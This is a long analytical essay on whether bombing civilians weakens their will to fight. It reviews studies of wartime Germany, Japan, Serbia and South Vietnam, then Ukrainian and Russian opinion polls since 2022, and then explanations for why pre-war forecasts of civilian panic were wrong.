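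The range of American bombers provided a second test. The B-17 could normally carry a full load about 985 kilometres from its English bases. More than half the towns within this range were bombed, compared with fewer than a tenth of those beyond it. Adena and colleagues compared towns up to about 170 kilometres on either side of this limit and found more resistance just inside it. They estimated that doubling the tonnage raised resistance by about 12 per cent. Both tests suggest that bombing increased resistance, although the range test assumes that towns on either side of the limit were otherwise alike.

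A more serious problem is that court records count only the people whom the regime caught. If the Gestapo searched harder after a raid, recorded resistance could rise even if actual resistance did not. The researchers dated each case from when the resistance began, and the arrest came in the same month in only 12.5 per cent of cases. Adjusting for the number of arrests hardly changed the result. If the Allies had been targeting rebellious towns, future bombing might have predicted present resistance, but it did not. These checks make a real rise in opposition likely, but neighbours may still have become more willing to report a defeatist remark after a raid.

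Bombing increased resistance to the Nazi regime more where Germans could hear the BBC. With the best reception, doubling the tonnage raised resistance by 8.3 per cent, while with the worst reception the effect was close to zero. Adena and colleagues suggest that the broadcasts and the bombs together persuaded people that Germany was losing. If so, bombing worked partly by showing people that their side could not win, which is closer to denial than to punishment.

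The study also found a change among supporters of the war. It followed 352 leading fighter pilots, who each shot down an average of 1.9 aircraft a month. After the first raid on a pilot's home town, his monthly total fell by about 0.4 to 0.6. His risk of being killed, captured or badly wounded also fell, which suggests that he was flying more cautiously. The drop was larger among pilots based far from home, so damage to nearby airfields does not explain it.

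Adena and colleagues' conclusion that attacks on cities "largely worked as intended" goes further than their results allow. Douhet and Trenchard had expected a revolt that would end the war, but the study found a modest rise in a rare and very dangerous activity. The researchers attribute the lack of an uprising to the Gestapo's ruthlessness.

### Japanese votes after the war

Inoue and colleagues studied elections in 300 Japanese cities from 1958 to 2021 to see whether the war changed how people voted. They measured support for rearmament by votes for the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which was founded in 1955 and has long wanted to revise the article of Japan's constitution that renounces war.

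They argue that both the destruction of cities and the deaths of soldiers depended heavily on luck. In March 1945 American bombers dropped about 1,600 tons of incendiaries on Tokyo and killed about 100,000 people. Four days later they dropped slightly more on Osaka and killed about 8,000, largely because Tokyo had been drier and windier. The Japanese army formed regiments from men of the same area, so soldiers from a whole town could share the same good or bad luck. Only 162 of the 2,727 men in a regiment from Kagoshima survived Iwo Jima, while a regiment from Fukuoka spent the war in Taiwan and saw no combat.

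No records give soldiers' deaths by city, so the researchers inferred them from the 1950 census, taking a high ratio of women to men aged 20 to 44 as a sign that a city had lost many soldiers. Men moving away for work could also raise this ratio, but the ratios in other age groups did not predict how a city voted.

In the 2026 revision, soldiers' deaths and urban destruction had opposite effects on the LDP's vote share. In elections before Japan changed its voting system in 1994, the party's share was 10.1 percentage points higher in a city at the 90th percentile for military deaths than in one at the 10th, while the same comparison for destroyed buildings showed a share 3.4 points lower. After 1994 both effects were 30 to 40 per cent as large, but they were still present in 2021. Inoue and colleagues link the weakening to the LDP's coalitions with pacifist parties, which made it less likely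 to deliver rearmament.

The effect of civilian deaths is much less certain. The estimate has the same sign as the one for soldiers' deaths, but it is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Only Hiroshima and Nagasaki lost more than 2 per cent of their people to bombing, so there was little variation to study. The estimate therefore does not show whether killing civilians made Japanese voters more pacifist or more militarist.

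The result for buildings also calls for caution, because the Americans concentrated their bombing on larger cities, which may have moved away from the LDP for other reasons. When Inoue and colleagues allowed for whether a city had many farm workers, who tend to support the LDP, the estimated effect of destruction before 1994 shrank by about a quarter but remained statistically significant. Destroyed cities also gave more votes to the Communist Party, the most firmly pacifist party, which fits the explanation that voters there were turning against rearmament.

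The researchers recalculated the result of the 1960 election as if no buildings had been destroyed. The LDP would have won 313 seats instead of 296, just enough for the two-thirds majority in the lower house that it needed to change the constitution. This calculation assumes that everything else about postwar Japan would have been the same. Inoue and colleagues also acknowledge that the study cannot show whether bombing weakened support for the war while it was going on.

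### Serbian votes after 1999

Elections under Milošević were unfair, but his government could lose them, so the political effects of bombing can be tested in Serbia in a way that they could not be in Nazi Germany. Popovic compared the vote for Milošević's party in 108 municipalities that NATO bombed and 52 that it did not, using local elections in 1992, 1996 and 2000. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the vote in the unbombed municipalities from the change in the bombed ones. This removes the effect of any lasting difference between the two groups, as long as the vote would have changed by the same amount in both without the bombing.

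The regime's share of the vote fell by 2.6 percentage points more in bombed municipalities than in others. Popovic's abstract has "2.6 per cent", but the calculations use vote shares, so the correct unit is percentage points. The Radical Party, which governed with Milošević during the bombing, lost 3.8 points. Turnout did not change detectably, so there is no sign that the regime's supporters stayed at home.

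Popovic argues that voters blamed the government for failing to repair the economic damage. Factories had closed, wages had fallen and many homes had lost power in the winter after the war. The regime seems to have benefited from a rally effect earlier, when Milošević's approval doubled between 1997 and 1998 as fighting grew in Kosovo and Western governments increased their pressure. His approval reached its lowest point after the bombing.

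The evidence for a local effect is weaker than Popovic's main result suggests. Popovic also ran the analysis as if the bombing had happened before the 1996 election. This should have shown no effect, but it showed a fall of 2.2 points, nearly as large as the main result. The margin of error included zero, so this does not disprove the finding, but it does suggest that the bombed municipalities may already have been turning against Milošević. Popovic's estimates imply an additional fall of only about 1 to 1.5 points when measured from 1996 alone.

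On the other hand, comparing municipalities could understate the total effect. A family in a town that NATO never hit could still lose its electricity, wages or pension. If such hardship reduced Milošević's vote everywhere, the comparison would not measure that part of the loss.

### Bombing and control of villages in Vietnam

In South Vietnam, by contrast, the bombers were on the side of the government whose villages they hit. Kocher and colleagues studied more than 10,000 hamlets (small settlements) between July and December 1969. American advisers rated each hamlet on a five-point scale from full government control to full control by the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. The researchers counted air attacks within two kilometres of each hamlet in September and checked who controlled it in December.

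Of the hamlets that the Viet Cong fully controlled in July, 74 per cent of those bombed in September were still fully controlled in December, compared with 51 per cent of the others. Among hamlets under moderate Viet Cong control, half of those that were not bombed had moved towards the government by December, compared with 39 per cent of those that were.

American aircraft mostly attacked where the Viet Cong was already strong, so these figures alone could show only that strong insurgents were hard to dislodge. To address this, Kocher and colleagues matched bombed hamlets with similar ones that had not been bombed. They also used each hamlet's control ratings in July and August to predict bombing in September, while holding its September rating constant. With both methods, they again found that bombing was associated with greater Viet Cong control.

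The second method depends on the strong assumption that, after accounting for the September rating, the earlier ratings affected control in December only through bombing. Three months of ratings may reflect loyalties, or a network of hidden insurgents, that a single month's rating does not capture. The study is therefore much less like a natural experiment than the German one, in which the variation came from the wind. Adena and colleagues also cite a separate study by Dell and Querubin, which found that American bombing reduced support for the South Vietnamese government.

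Kocher and colleagues offer a plausible reason why bombing might backfire. People can protect themselves from selective violence by staying out of the insurgency, but bombing harms neutral people as well as fighters. Neutrality then no longer offers much safety, so joining an armed group that promises protection becomes more attractive.

In Chechnya, by contrast, the political scientist Jason Lyall found fewer insurgent attacks from villages that Russian forces had shelled almost at random. Kocher and colleagues suggest that Chechnya's more local insurgents may have been easier for communities to restrain. They also point out that attacks are a poor measure of insurgent strength, since insurgents who fully control a village have little need to attack there. Their own study measures who controls a village, which is different from whom its residents prefer, since people may obey whichever armed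 group is nearest.

### Lower support without surrender

These studies measure a different step between a bomb and a political decision than Pape's work does, so they do not contradict it. The outcomes in the four countries show how loosely bombing and political decisions are connected.

| Country | Estimated effect of bombing | When it appeared | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | More resistance cases | In the same month | Fought until Allied armies had overrun the country |
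| Japan | Fewer votes for the party favouring rearmament | From 1958 to 2021 | Surrendered in 1945, for disputed reasons |
| Serbia | Fewer votes for the regime | 15 months after the war | Gave up Kosovo after 78 days |
| South Vietnam | More Viet Cong control | Within three months | Faced no demand from the bombers, who were its allies |

If bombing reduces support for a government from 60 to 50 per cent, a government facing an election next month may have to change course, but a dictatorship that can stay in power with the loyalty of its police and a fifth of the population can carry on. Its leaders may even have more reason to fight if they expect to be killed if they lose. Milošević conceded more than a year before voters could punish him at the polls, so their votes cannot have made him concede, although fear of public anger might have contributed.

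These studies also can't measure bombing's effect on the country as a whole, because they compare bombed towns with other towns. If news of a raid made the whole country rally, but people in the bombed towns rallied a little less, the comparison would make it look as if bombing had reduced support. Adena and colleagues' findings are therefore compatible with either a rise or a fall in support for the regime across Germany.

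Bombing does sometimes affect morale. The German study found changes in the conduct of both people who risked execution to oppose the regime and pilots who fought for it. The Japanese and Serbian studies found changes in political support, though the Serbian evidence is less secure. The main evidence on mood is still what people told interviewers after the war. Adena and colleagues reanalysed the individual German answers and found that people in the most heavily bombed areas had concluded sooner that the war was lost. Pape's argument depends only on such effects rarely forcing a government to concede, and nothing in the four studies of people's behaviour contradicts that.

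## Evidence from people under missile and drone attack since 2022

Pollsters have questioned people in Ukraine and Russia while the attacks continued. These answers depend less on memory than those of German and Japanese civilians, whom the Bombing Survey could question only after their countries had surrendered.

### The forecast that Kyiv would fall

On 2 and 3 February 2022, three weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the most senior American officer, General Mark Milley, briefed members of Congress behind closed doors. According to congressional sources cited in Fox News' *Gen. Milley says Kyiv could fall within 72 hours*, he said an invasion could take the capital in three days and kill 15,000 Ukrainian and 4,000 Russian soldiers. Vladimir Putin hoped to overthrow the Ukrainian government within days (Getmansky, Grushetsky and colleagues, *Red lines versus negotiables*,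 2025). But Russian forces met strong resistance and pulled back after a few weeks. In early April, Fox News reported, Milley told Congress that the war could last for years.

These forecasts, like many made before 1914, assumed that the attacker's army would win quickly. Milley said only that Kyiv "could" fall, and his reported figures were about soldiers. Neither shows whether he expected civilians to panic or press for surrender, so the error may have been purely military. Russia's later campaign against Ukrainian cities is a better test of how attacks affect civilians.

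### The weight of the attacks

*The Geography of Coercion* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes Russia's missile and drone campaign against Ukraine as a classic punishment strategy. Many strikes also serve a denial strategy by hitting the railways and depots that supply the front. Russia launched about 510 missiles and drones of all types in October 2022. In October 2025 it launched about 5,500 Shaheds, which are cheap drones that explode on impact, not counting other weapons. Reports of damage across Ukraine's regions rose from 358 in 2023 to 650 in 2024 and 1,553 in 2025.

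A Shahed typically carries about 50 kilograms of explosive. If all 5,500 had been armed and had reached a target, they would have delivered 275 tonnes in a month. German bombers dropped about 200 tons a night on London in autumn 1940, according to German records. Ukraine shot down many of the drones, and others were unarmed decoys. Russia also fires missiles with much larger warheads, and uses glide bombs and artillery near the front, but most Ukrainian cities have probably received far less explosive than London did. However, the attacks have continued for years and often target the power grid in winter. One night of attacks in December 2025 left more than a million people without electricity.

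### Willingness to fight in the first weeks

Bartusevičius, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2023), in *Russia's attacks on civilians strengthen Ukrainian resistance*, tested whether attacks deterred people from resisting. They surveyed 1,081 Ukrainians online in March 2022 and 811 of the same people in April. Respondents reported how often attacks had affected them, their family and friends, or their acquaintances in the previous two weeks. They also rated how likely they were to care for victims, help with supplies, fight from defensive positions and fight in open battle.

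In both months, people who reported more attacks were more willing to resist. This comparison could be misleading, because someone with many friends in the army might both hear of more attacks and be readier to fight. The researchers therefore checked whether the same person's willingness changed between March and April as the attacks around them became more or less frequent. With attacks and willingness both measured from 0 to 1, going from the fewest attacks to the most was associated with a 0.05 increase in willingness to resist, with a margin of error from 0.00 to 0.11. The increase was clear only for fighting from defensive positions, one of the four activities.

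These results make it unlikely that the attacks substantially reduced people's willingness to resist. They are weaker evidence that the attacks strengthened it, despite the paper's title. The sample was also limited to people aged 18 to 55 in towns of at least 50,000, and the second survey ended only seven weeks into the war.

Any rally effect had probably begun before the March survey. *Response to collective threat* has a rare baseline, a survey of 2,053 people in Ukraine that ran from 18 to 23 February 2022 and ended the day before the invasion. A second survey, of 1,007 people in August, found that the invasion had unified Ukrainians across ethnic, linguistic, religious and regional lines. The first survey was in person and the second by telephone, which could explain part of the difference.

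### Terms that people would and would not accept

A person can be willing to fight and still be open to a settlement. Getmansky and colleagues tried to separate terms Ukrainians would bargain over from "red lines" they would not cross. In July 2022 they surveyed 3,016 people by telephone and 1,729 online about a hypothetical peace agreement. Under the agreement, the violence would stop, Russian troops would return to where they had been before the invasion, and Russia would recognise Ukraine as a legitimate, independent country. About 60 per cent supported it.

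The researchers then added one of four conditions, chosen at random:

- President Volodymyr Zelensky would have to resign.
- Ukraine would have to recognise Crimea, which Russia seized in 2014, as Russian.
- Ukraine would have to give up ever joining the European Union.
- People in the Russian-backed separatist areas of Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, would vote on which country to belong to.

Every condition reduced support. The Donbas vote reduced it least, while the conditions on Crimea and the EU were among the least acceptable.

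Two weeks later the online group answered many of the same questions again. Those who had experienced more violence in the meantime had become more open to concessions, with a difference of about 10 points on a 100-point scale between the least and most exposed. They were more willing to recognise the separatist areas as independent, shrink the army and give up on joining the EU, although all three were unpopular. Seeing wounded people had the most consistent effect. This is some of the best evidence from Ukraine that violence can push people towards concessions, as theorists of punishment expected, but it covers only two weeks, and people's general willingness to negotiate did not clearly change.

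By May 2023 support for the basic agreement had fallen to about 50 per cent, and opposition to the Donbas vote had grown. Getmansky and colleagues suggest that long exposure to violence had hardened attitudes. People who knew an above-average number of those killed were 5.6 percentage points less likely to support an agreement. But neither exposure to gunfire nor the number of injured people someone knew made a detectable difference.

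The researchers' other explanation, optimism about the war, fits later events better. In May 2023 many Ukrainians expected their army's coming counter-offensive to succeed, and only 33 per cent supported negotiating with Russia. The offensive stalled, and by November support for negotiating had risen to 42 per cent. If accumulated violence had been the main reason for the earlier hardening, six more months of attacks should have hardened attitudes further.

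### Would higher costs change people's minds?

In *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?*, Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon (2026) studied how Ukrainians weigh their country's aims against the deaths and nuclear risk of fighting for them. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they showed 2,580 people pairs of possible strategies for the war. Each strategy had a territorial outcome, a political outcome, expected civilian and military deaths, and a risk of a Russian nuclear strike. The researchers varied these features at random to estimate how much each one affected people's choices. They had run the same experiment in July 2022.

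| | July 2022 | Winter 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in support for a strategy that ends with a Russian-controlled government | 36 points | About 31 points |
| Fall in support for a strategy that gives up Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk | 20 points | 12 points |
| Rejected a Russian-controlled government when the choice allowed it | 79% | 76–77% |
| Then chose to keep all territory, whatever the cost | 72% | 65% |

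Opposition to Russian control had hardly changed, but people had become more willing to accept the loss of territory or a neutral Ukraine outside the EU and NATO. Deaths and nuclear risk changed people's choices by less than 6 percentage points when two strategies led to different political or territorial outcomes, but people gave them much more weight when the outcomes were the same. People cared about the deaths, but most would not accept a worse outcome to avoid them.

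Half the sample saw figures of up to 160,000 military deaths in a year and a nuclear risk of up to 45 per cent, compared with maximums of 24,000 military deaths over three months and a 15 per cent nuclear risk in the original version. Tripling the highest nuclear risk increased its effect by only 4 points. But reading figures on a tablet is different from losing a relative or going through a winter without heating, so the experiment cannot show how people would respond if the actual deaths and nuclear risk rose that far.

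In both years, people more affected by the war were less opposed to concessions, particularly in eastern Ukraine and in the regions that Russia invaded first. Opinion had not changed more in places with more shelling, which weakens the case that the whole country had softened by 2024 because more people had been affected. However, Dill and colleagues mostly compared different people from the same places, so they could have missed changes within individuals, such as some residents hardening while their neighbours softened, which would leave the local average unchanged.

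### Four years of polls on giving up territory

The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) has repeatedly asked Ukrainians to choose between two statements about peace. In KIIS's *Readiness of the Ukrainian population for territorial concessions*, the first is that Ukraine may give up some territory to achieve peace as quickly as possible and keep its independence. The second is that Ukraine should not give up any territory under any circumstances, even if this prolongs the war.

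In May 2022, only about 8 to 10 per cent of Ukrainians would give up territory and more than 80 per cent were against it, according to the analysis site Re:Russia (2024). Bukvy's *1 in 3 Ukrainians say they can accept territorial concessions* reports that by October 2024 the figures were 32 and 58 per cent. Willingness reached 39 per cent in February 2025 and then declined, according to Ukrinform's *Over half of Ukrainians stand firm against any territorial concessions*. In the most recent survey on this question, from November and December 2025, 33 per cent would give up territory, 53 per cent would not and 14 per cent were undecided (Pohorilov 2026, *Most Ukrainians reject territorial concessions, 39% back freezing the front line*).

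| Survey date | Would give up some territory |
|---|---|
| May 2022 | 8–10% |
| May 2023 | 10% |
| December 2023 | 19% |
| May 2024 | 32% |
| October 2024 | 32% |
| February 2025 | 39% |
| May–June 2025 | 38% |
| November–December 2025 | 33% |

Ukrainians' willingness to give up territory increased most between May 2023 and May 2024, after the counter-offensive failed. Reports of damage from Russian strikes increased most in 2025, yet willingness was almost the same at the end of that year as in October 2024. The timing suggests that many people changed their minds because victory looked less likely, which is closer to denial than to punishment. But this is only a comparison of dates, and other things changed too, including that the United States began pressing Ukraine to negotiate in early 2025.

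In January 2026 KIIS began asking more specifically whether Ukraine should withdraw from the parts of Donbas it still holds in exchange for American and European security guarantees. At first 52 per cent called this unacceptable and 40 per cent would accept it, according to Novinite's *52% of Ukrainians Reject Giving Up Donbas, 40% Open to Concessions* (2026). By the survey of 21 November to 2 December, after a year of heavy strikes, opposition had risen to 61 per cent and acceptance had fallen to 33 per cent, as Grushetskyi (2026), the institute's executive director, reports in *Opinions and views of Ukrainians on issues of war and peace*.

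The number of Ukrainians who say they would "give up land" depends heavily on the terms of the offer. KIIS gave randomly chosen groups different versions of the Donbas question. If Ukraine had to withdraw first and the American guarantees were limited, 19 per cent would accept, but 42 per cent would if Western troops arrived first with a duty to repel any new attack. Between 320 and 355 people answered each version, giving a margin of error of about 7 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. *Majority of Ukrainians back peace deal with territorial concessions if framed positively* (bne IntelliNews, March 2026) reported that 61 per cent would support a deal involving territorial concessions if it also brought EU membership by 2027, security guarantees and reconstruction. Many of the Ukrainians who reject an offer may do so because they doubt that the other side will keep to it.

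In the latest survey, KIIS also found that 55 per cent of people were ready to endure the war for as long as necessary, down from 62–63 per cent in October. Most of those who dropped that answer seem to have become undecided, since the undecided share rose from 11–13 to 18 per cent. The share who would endure only a few months to half a year rose from 21 to 24 per cent. Grushetskyi suggests that Russian attacks on civilians, political events and the start of a winter with power cuts may all have contributed. A year earlier, the bombardment and blackouts had not weakened Ukrainians' resistance, according to Re:Russia's *Between the Inevitable and the Unreliable* (2026).

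Local results are harder to interpret. РБК-Україна's *Чи готовий Київ до територіальних поступок після масованих атак РФ* (2026) reports that after mass ballistic missile attacks on Kyiv in the summer of 2026, the share of residents who would exchange Donbas for guarantees fell from 34 to 26 per cent. By early December, the share of people ready to endure the war for as long as necessary had fallen from 76 to 63 per cent in Kyiv but had risen from 47–48 to 56 per cent in the east, according to h.ua's *Готовність терпіти війну знизилася до 55%* (2026). A national sample of about 1,000 is likely to include only around 100 people from Kyiv, so changes of this size in one city could be largely due to chance.

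### The people and opinions that polls miss

About 6.5 million Ukrainians have fled abroad. KIIS's telephone polls leave out anyone who left after the invasion began, as well as people living under Russian occupation. If people abroad made up a fifth of all adults, and half of them would give up territory compared with 33 per cent of those still in Ukraine, the figure for everyone would be about 36 per cent. Such an omission might change a national total only slightly, but it could seriously distort a comparison between places, as the movement of evacuees did in the German interviews of 1945.

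Few of the people pollsters try to reach take part. The response rate in Getmansky and colleagues' first telephone survey was about 9 per cent. *A grim reality and a brighter future* (2026), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, adds that polls miss soldiers at the front, many of whom strongly oppose territorial concessions. Leaving them out could make the country look readier to compromise than it is, while leaving out refugees could have the opposite effect.

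People may also hide views that sound unpatriotic. When KIIS asked people about their own trust in Zelensky, 61 per cent said they trusted him, but when it asked about an acquaintance, 53 per cent said the acquaintance did. The gap may mean that some people hid their own distrust, or that they thought their acquaintances were more critical than themselves. Dill and colleagues reduced the pressure to sound patriotic by having people enter their answers on a tablet without the interviewer's involvement.

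The effects of the attacks are also hard to separate from those of other wartime events. As the war went on, nearly everyone in Ukraine was exposed to more violence, but people also lost relatives, saw offensives fail and heard about changes in foreign support. Comparing heavily and lightly attacked towns controls for some of these national influences but, as in the German and Serbian studies, misses any effect the attacks had on the whole country.

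### How Russians responded to Ukrainian attacks

Ukraine has increasingly attacked targets inside Russia, including oil refineries and transport hubs. CSIS's *Russian Attitudes Are Shifting as the War's Effects Come Home*, from mid-2026, examines Russian opinion after these attacks and earlier shocks, and finds that short military shocks often produced only limited rallies in public support. After more intense drone strikes in April and May 2026, support for the war seems to have risen at first, but Putin's approval did not. In the Russian border regions, which Ukraine has attacked repeatedly, many people adapted, and support for the war stayed above the national average. But surveys there found growing fatigue and emotional exhaustion.

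Personal hardship was linked to a different reaction. In the border regions, people who had lived with curfews, restrictions on movement or shortages of food and medicine were about 1.5 times as likely to support negotiations and a withdrawal of troops. CSIS argues that nationally, too, economic conditions mattered more than military events. Between January 2024 and March 2026, the share of Russians who said their finances had worsened rose from 20 to 41 per cent. In a recent poll, a record 81 per cent said they would support ending the war tomorrow.

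The economic evidence is mostly correlational. Better-off Russians have generally supported the war more, but some of them profit from wartime spending, and people who support the government may also describe the economy more favourably. Military and economic shocks are also hard to separate. CSIS lists four events that were followed by lower support for the war and for Putin: Western sanctions in 2022, the call-up of reservists that September, the mutiny by the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin in 2023, and Ukraine's ground incursion into the Kursk region in 2024. Only the first was mainly economic, and the last was a military attack. Russians may have reacted less to whether a shock was military or economic than to whether it threatened their own families or made the state look as if it had lost control.

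CSIS attributes the mixed reactions partly to differences between two groups of government supporters. "Hawks", about 15 per cent of Russians, want tougher military action and are more likely to rally after an attack. "Loyalists", about 35 to 40 per cent, mainly want to be left alone and tend to withdraw their support when the war affects them personally. Average national support can therefore stay steady while support rises in one group and falls in the other.

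Fear of the authorities could distort Russian answers more than Ukrainian ones. CSIS cites methodological studies that found Russian polls probably overstate national support for the war by no more than several percentage points. It accepts that the distortion may be greater in the border regions, where repression is heavier and many people were reluctant to answer sensitive questions.

Russians who want the war to end do not necessarily accept Ukraine's terms. About two-thirds favoured a ceasefire with concessions on both sides, but only about 18 per cent supported returning occupied territory. CSIS doubts that public opinion alone will make the Kremlin stop fighting. It expects the fuel shortages caused by the refinery strikes to put pressure on the government by making public frustration harder to manage and gradually reducing the resources available for the war.

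## Why the forecasts went wrong

Before 1914 most armies planned for a quick victory, while governments feared that their own people would refuse to fight. In the 1930s British officials overestimated air raid casualties and expected Londoners to panic. Supporters of area bombing later expected it to shorten the war by breaking German civilians' morale. Some of these forecasts were hopeful and others gloomy, but all the forecasters expected people to give way sooner than they did.

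These errors have at least seven explanations, none of which covers every case. In the table, "strong" means that records from the time or surveys made soon afterwards support the explanation.

| Explanation | Error it would produce | 1914 | Britain in 1939 | Bombing of Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation from a few cases | Wrong numbers, too high or too low | Partial | Strong for casualties, weak for panic | Partial |
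| Poor analogies | A wrong picture of how people behave | Partial | Strong for the psychiatrists | Partial |
| Organisational interest | Claims that suit the forecaster's own service | Partial | Strong for the Air Staff only | Partial |
| Low opinion of crowds and the poor | Too much panic and disorder | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| Duty to plan for the worst | Too much harm at home | Weak | Strong | Does not fit |
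| Omission of adaptation | Errors that grow as the war goes on | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Missing link between mood and policy | Right about misery, wrong about politics | Partial | Untested | Strong |

### Extrapolation from a few raids

The clearest example of extrapolation is the Air Staff's figure of 50 casualties per ton of bombs, which came from sixteen night raids. But a small sample can mislead in either direction, so the small sample size alone does not explain why the British estimates were mostly too high. Officials also chose which samples to use, and their figures for property damage and for Barcelona came from unusually destructive periods.

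Extrapolation explains even less about panic, because people drew opposite conclusions from the same raids. Winston Churchill drew both, according to *Flights of Fancy* (Lindley, 2006), a study of British and American planning for air war. As minister of munitions in 1917, he told the Cabinet that a severe night raid cut munitions output to a fifth, mainly because workers stayed away, and he hoped bombing Germany would have a similar effect. But he also wrote during the war that German raids had roused the British people's fighting spirit, and that nothing suggested the Germans "could be cowed into submission" either.

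### Misleading analogies

Lindley argues that Britain planned badly partly because it had too much experience to choose from. An analogy assumes that two situations that share one feature will share another. Leaders may use analogies to decide what to do or to justify what they already want to do. British airmen could draw on the raids of 1914–18 and on "air control", the use of aircraft to police the colonies. In Iraq, air control cost £8 million, against an army estimate of £20 million. Aircraft there usually flew in clear weather against people with no air force, so these campaigns were a poor guide to a war with Germany. But two future heads of Bomber Command had learned their profession in them. As late as September 1941, the Air Ministry's bomber directorate described attacks on German morale as "an adaptation, though on a greatly magnified scale, of Air Control".

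The United States had much less experience of air war than Britain, and nobody had bombed its cities. An American survey after the First World War concluded that attacks on morale were not a productive use of bombers, and American planners concentrated on industry. Lindley takes this contrast as evidence that Britain's greater experience did harm. A comparison of two countries can't establish this, because the Americans also had less to fear from bombers. They also made the serious mistake of believing that bombers could defend themselves. In August 1943 they lost 16 per cent of the force that attacked Schweinfurt and Regensburg without fighter escort.

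British psychiatrists relied on a different analogy. *Argument of Strain* reports that they often reasoned from servicemen of the First World War, and sometimes only from those who had broken down. They assumed that civilians would do worse because they had no uniform, training or discipline to hold them together. One psychiatrist feared that civilians would seek "infantile security", demanding food, warmth and protection like small children.

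This method could not produce a rate of breakdown, because a ward of 100 shell-shocked soldiers looks the same whether they came from 1,000 men under fire or from 100,000. The psychiatrists also overlooked some advantages that civilians had. A soldier had to stay at his post, far from his family, while a Londoner could sleep somewhere safer or keep the family together. Titmuss suspected that civilians might have stood the strain better than soldiers, though the evidence was not yet available when he wrote.

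### Organisational interest

The political scientists Jack Snyder and Stephen Van Evera made the best-known case that military organisations deceived themselves before 1914. They argued that general staffs, caught up in a "cult of the offensive", exaggerated the advantages of attack, which made war look winnable and urgent. Armies have reasons to prefer attacking, because an offensive justifies more men and money, lets the commander choose the time and place, and makes it easier to explain how the war will be won.

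If many German officers privately doubted that they could win quickly, as Förster argues, then some of them were not deceiving themselves, and may have promised victory because the army's standing depended on it. Either way, the army's interests would have led to the same public forecast, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart because most of the Prussian army's records are lost.

The evidence is better for the Royal Air Force. The government created it in April 1918 by merging the air arms of the army and navy, after daylight raids on London had shocked the Cabinet. Its case for staying separate rested largely on bombing, the one thing it could do without the other services. Lindley quotes a 1924 paper in which the Air Staff conceded that "the lessons of military history" seemed to favour attacking the enemy's airfields first, but said it was convinced that bombers should attack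 morale from the start.

In May 1928 Trenchard told the other service chiefs that an air force could defeat a nation without first defeating its armed forces. The head of the army, George Milne, replied that the raids on London "had no result except to harden the Nation's will to war". The head of the navy, Charles Madden, said much the same about German submarine attacks on shipping. Milne and Madden were closer to the truth, but they had as much to gain from their interpretation of the war as Trenchard had from his.

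This bias affected how the air force tested its ideas. In a 1930 exercise, one side sent 138 bombers against the enemy capital. The judges calculated that the attackers had lost 150 bombers, more than they had sent, but still ruled that the enemy had surrendered after three nights because its morale had collapsed.

Organisational interest explains where the doctrine came from better than it explains why others accepted it. The Home Office and the Ministry of Health gained nothing from an independent bomber force, and they had to find hospital beds for the expected casualties. Lindemann, who made the case for destroying German houses, was a physicist, not an air force officer. The air force also had a practical reason to hope that bombing whole cities would be enough, because it could not reliably hit a factory. In August 1941 an official inquiry, the Butt report, found that only a third of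 the bombers that attacked had come within five miles of their target.

### Low opinions of crowds and the urban poor

Many educated people between the wars had learned to distrust crowds. The French writer Gustave Le Bon had taught that a person in a mixed crowd becomes impulsive and loses judgement. Jones traces the British forecasts partly to Wilfred Trotter, a surgeon whose best-selling book warned that civilians without military discipline could turn into an "undisciplined civil mob". But Trotter also thought that giving civilians a role and reducing class divisions would help, so his theory did not require a gloomy forecast. *The Expected Consequences* cites the same book as evidence that some observers had seen great endurance in the British.

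Some planners thought of the public as a mass to control. In March 1939 the Ministry of Health, which was planning relief for air raid refugees, asked the India Office for an official experienced in the "management" of large numbers of people, and got a retired inspector-general of police. A 1940 psychiatric textbook described the "utter helplessness" of city people faced with simple tasks outside their ordinary work. Titmuss wondered whether the experts were too remote from the people they described.

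But Milne and Madden were senior officers too, and presumably trusted crowds no more than Trenchard did, yet they expected bombing to harden people. Distrust of the British poor also cannot explain forecasts that Germans would crack, especially those made after Londoners had held out. Anyone who still expected Germany to crack needed another reason, such as believing that Germans were less resilient or, correctly, that the bombing would be much heavier.

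### Planning for the worst

Part of the British error came from reasonable caution. *The Expected Attack* points out that officials had a duty to consider the worst possibilities. If a department prepares too few hospital beds, people die, which is worse than wasting money on too many. It can be right to prepare for an attack that will probably never come, as long as everyone remembers that the estimate describes that unlikely attack.

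The experts who produced the estimates knew how speculative they were, but the figures acquired "almost an inviolability" in the departments that used them. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments did not know where the figure of 50 casualties per ton had come from, but they kept using it in their calculations. Safety margins also compound when one department passes its figures to the next. If planners double the likely tonnage for safety, then double the casualty rate, then double the share of people who will break down, their final figure is eight times their best guess.

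In 1941 Churchill complained that the authorities had set aside 250,000 beds for air raid casualties and needed only 6,000. He thought these exaggerated forecasts had depressed the ministers responsible for policy before the war, and had played "a definite part" in their desertion of Czechoslovakia in 1938.

Planners' duty to prepare for the worst may explain the fears of 1914, such as the French army's allowance for reservists who might not report. It does not explain the hope of a short war, because a cautious general staff would have stocked shells for a long one. It also does not explain the bombing of Germany, because the worst case for an attacker is that bombing fails to break morale, and Lindemann's paper did not allow for that.

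### Adaptation, and the step from misery to policy

Forecasters often described the first blow but assumed that nothing would change afterward. Bloch and many bankers expected a great war to wreck public finance, but governments borrowed, printed money and rationed food for years. The British casualty estimates had the same flaw because they assumed a fixed rate of casualties per ton of bombs. Titmuss explains that this rate could not have lasted under thousands of tons a day. People would have left, died or gone to hospitals elsewhere, so each later bomb would have fallen among fewer people.

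Adaptation is a weaker explanation for the missing panic. Some psychiatrists expected a surge in psychiatric cases as soon as war broke out, or after the first raid, which was too early for anyone to have gotten used to bombing. The surge never came, so they were wrong about people's first reactions as well as their later ones. In Germany, people adapted mostly in their behavior. Most kept going to work, although many never got used to the raids.

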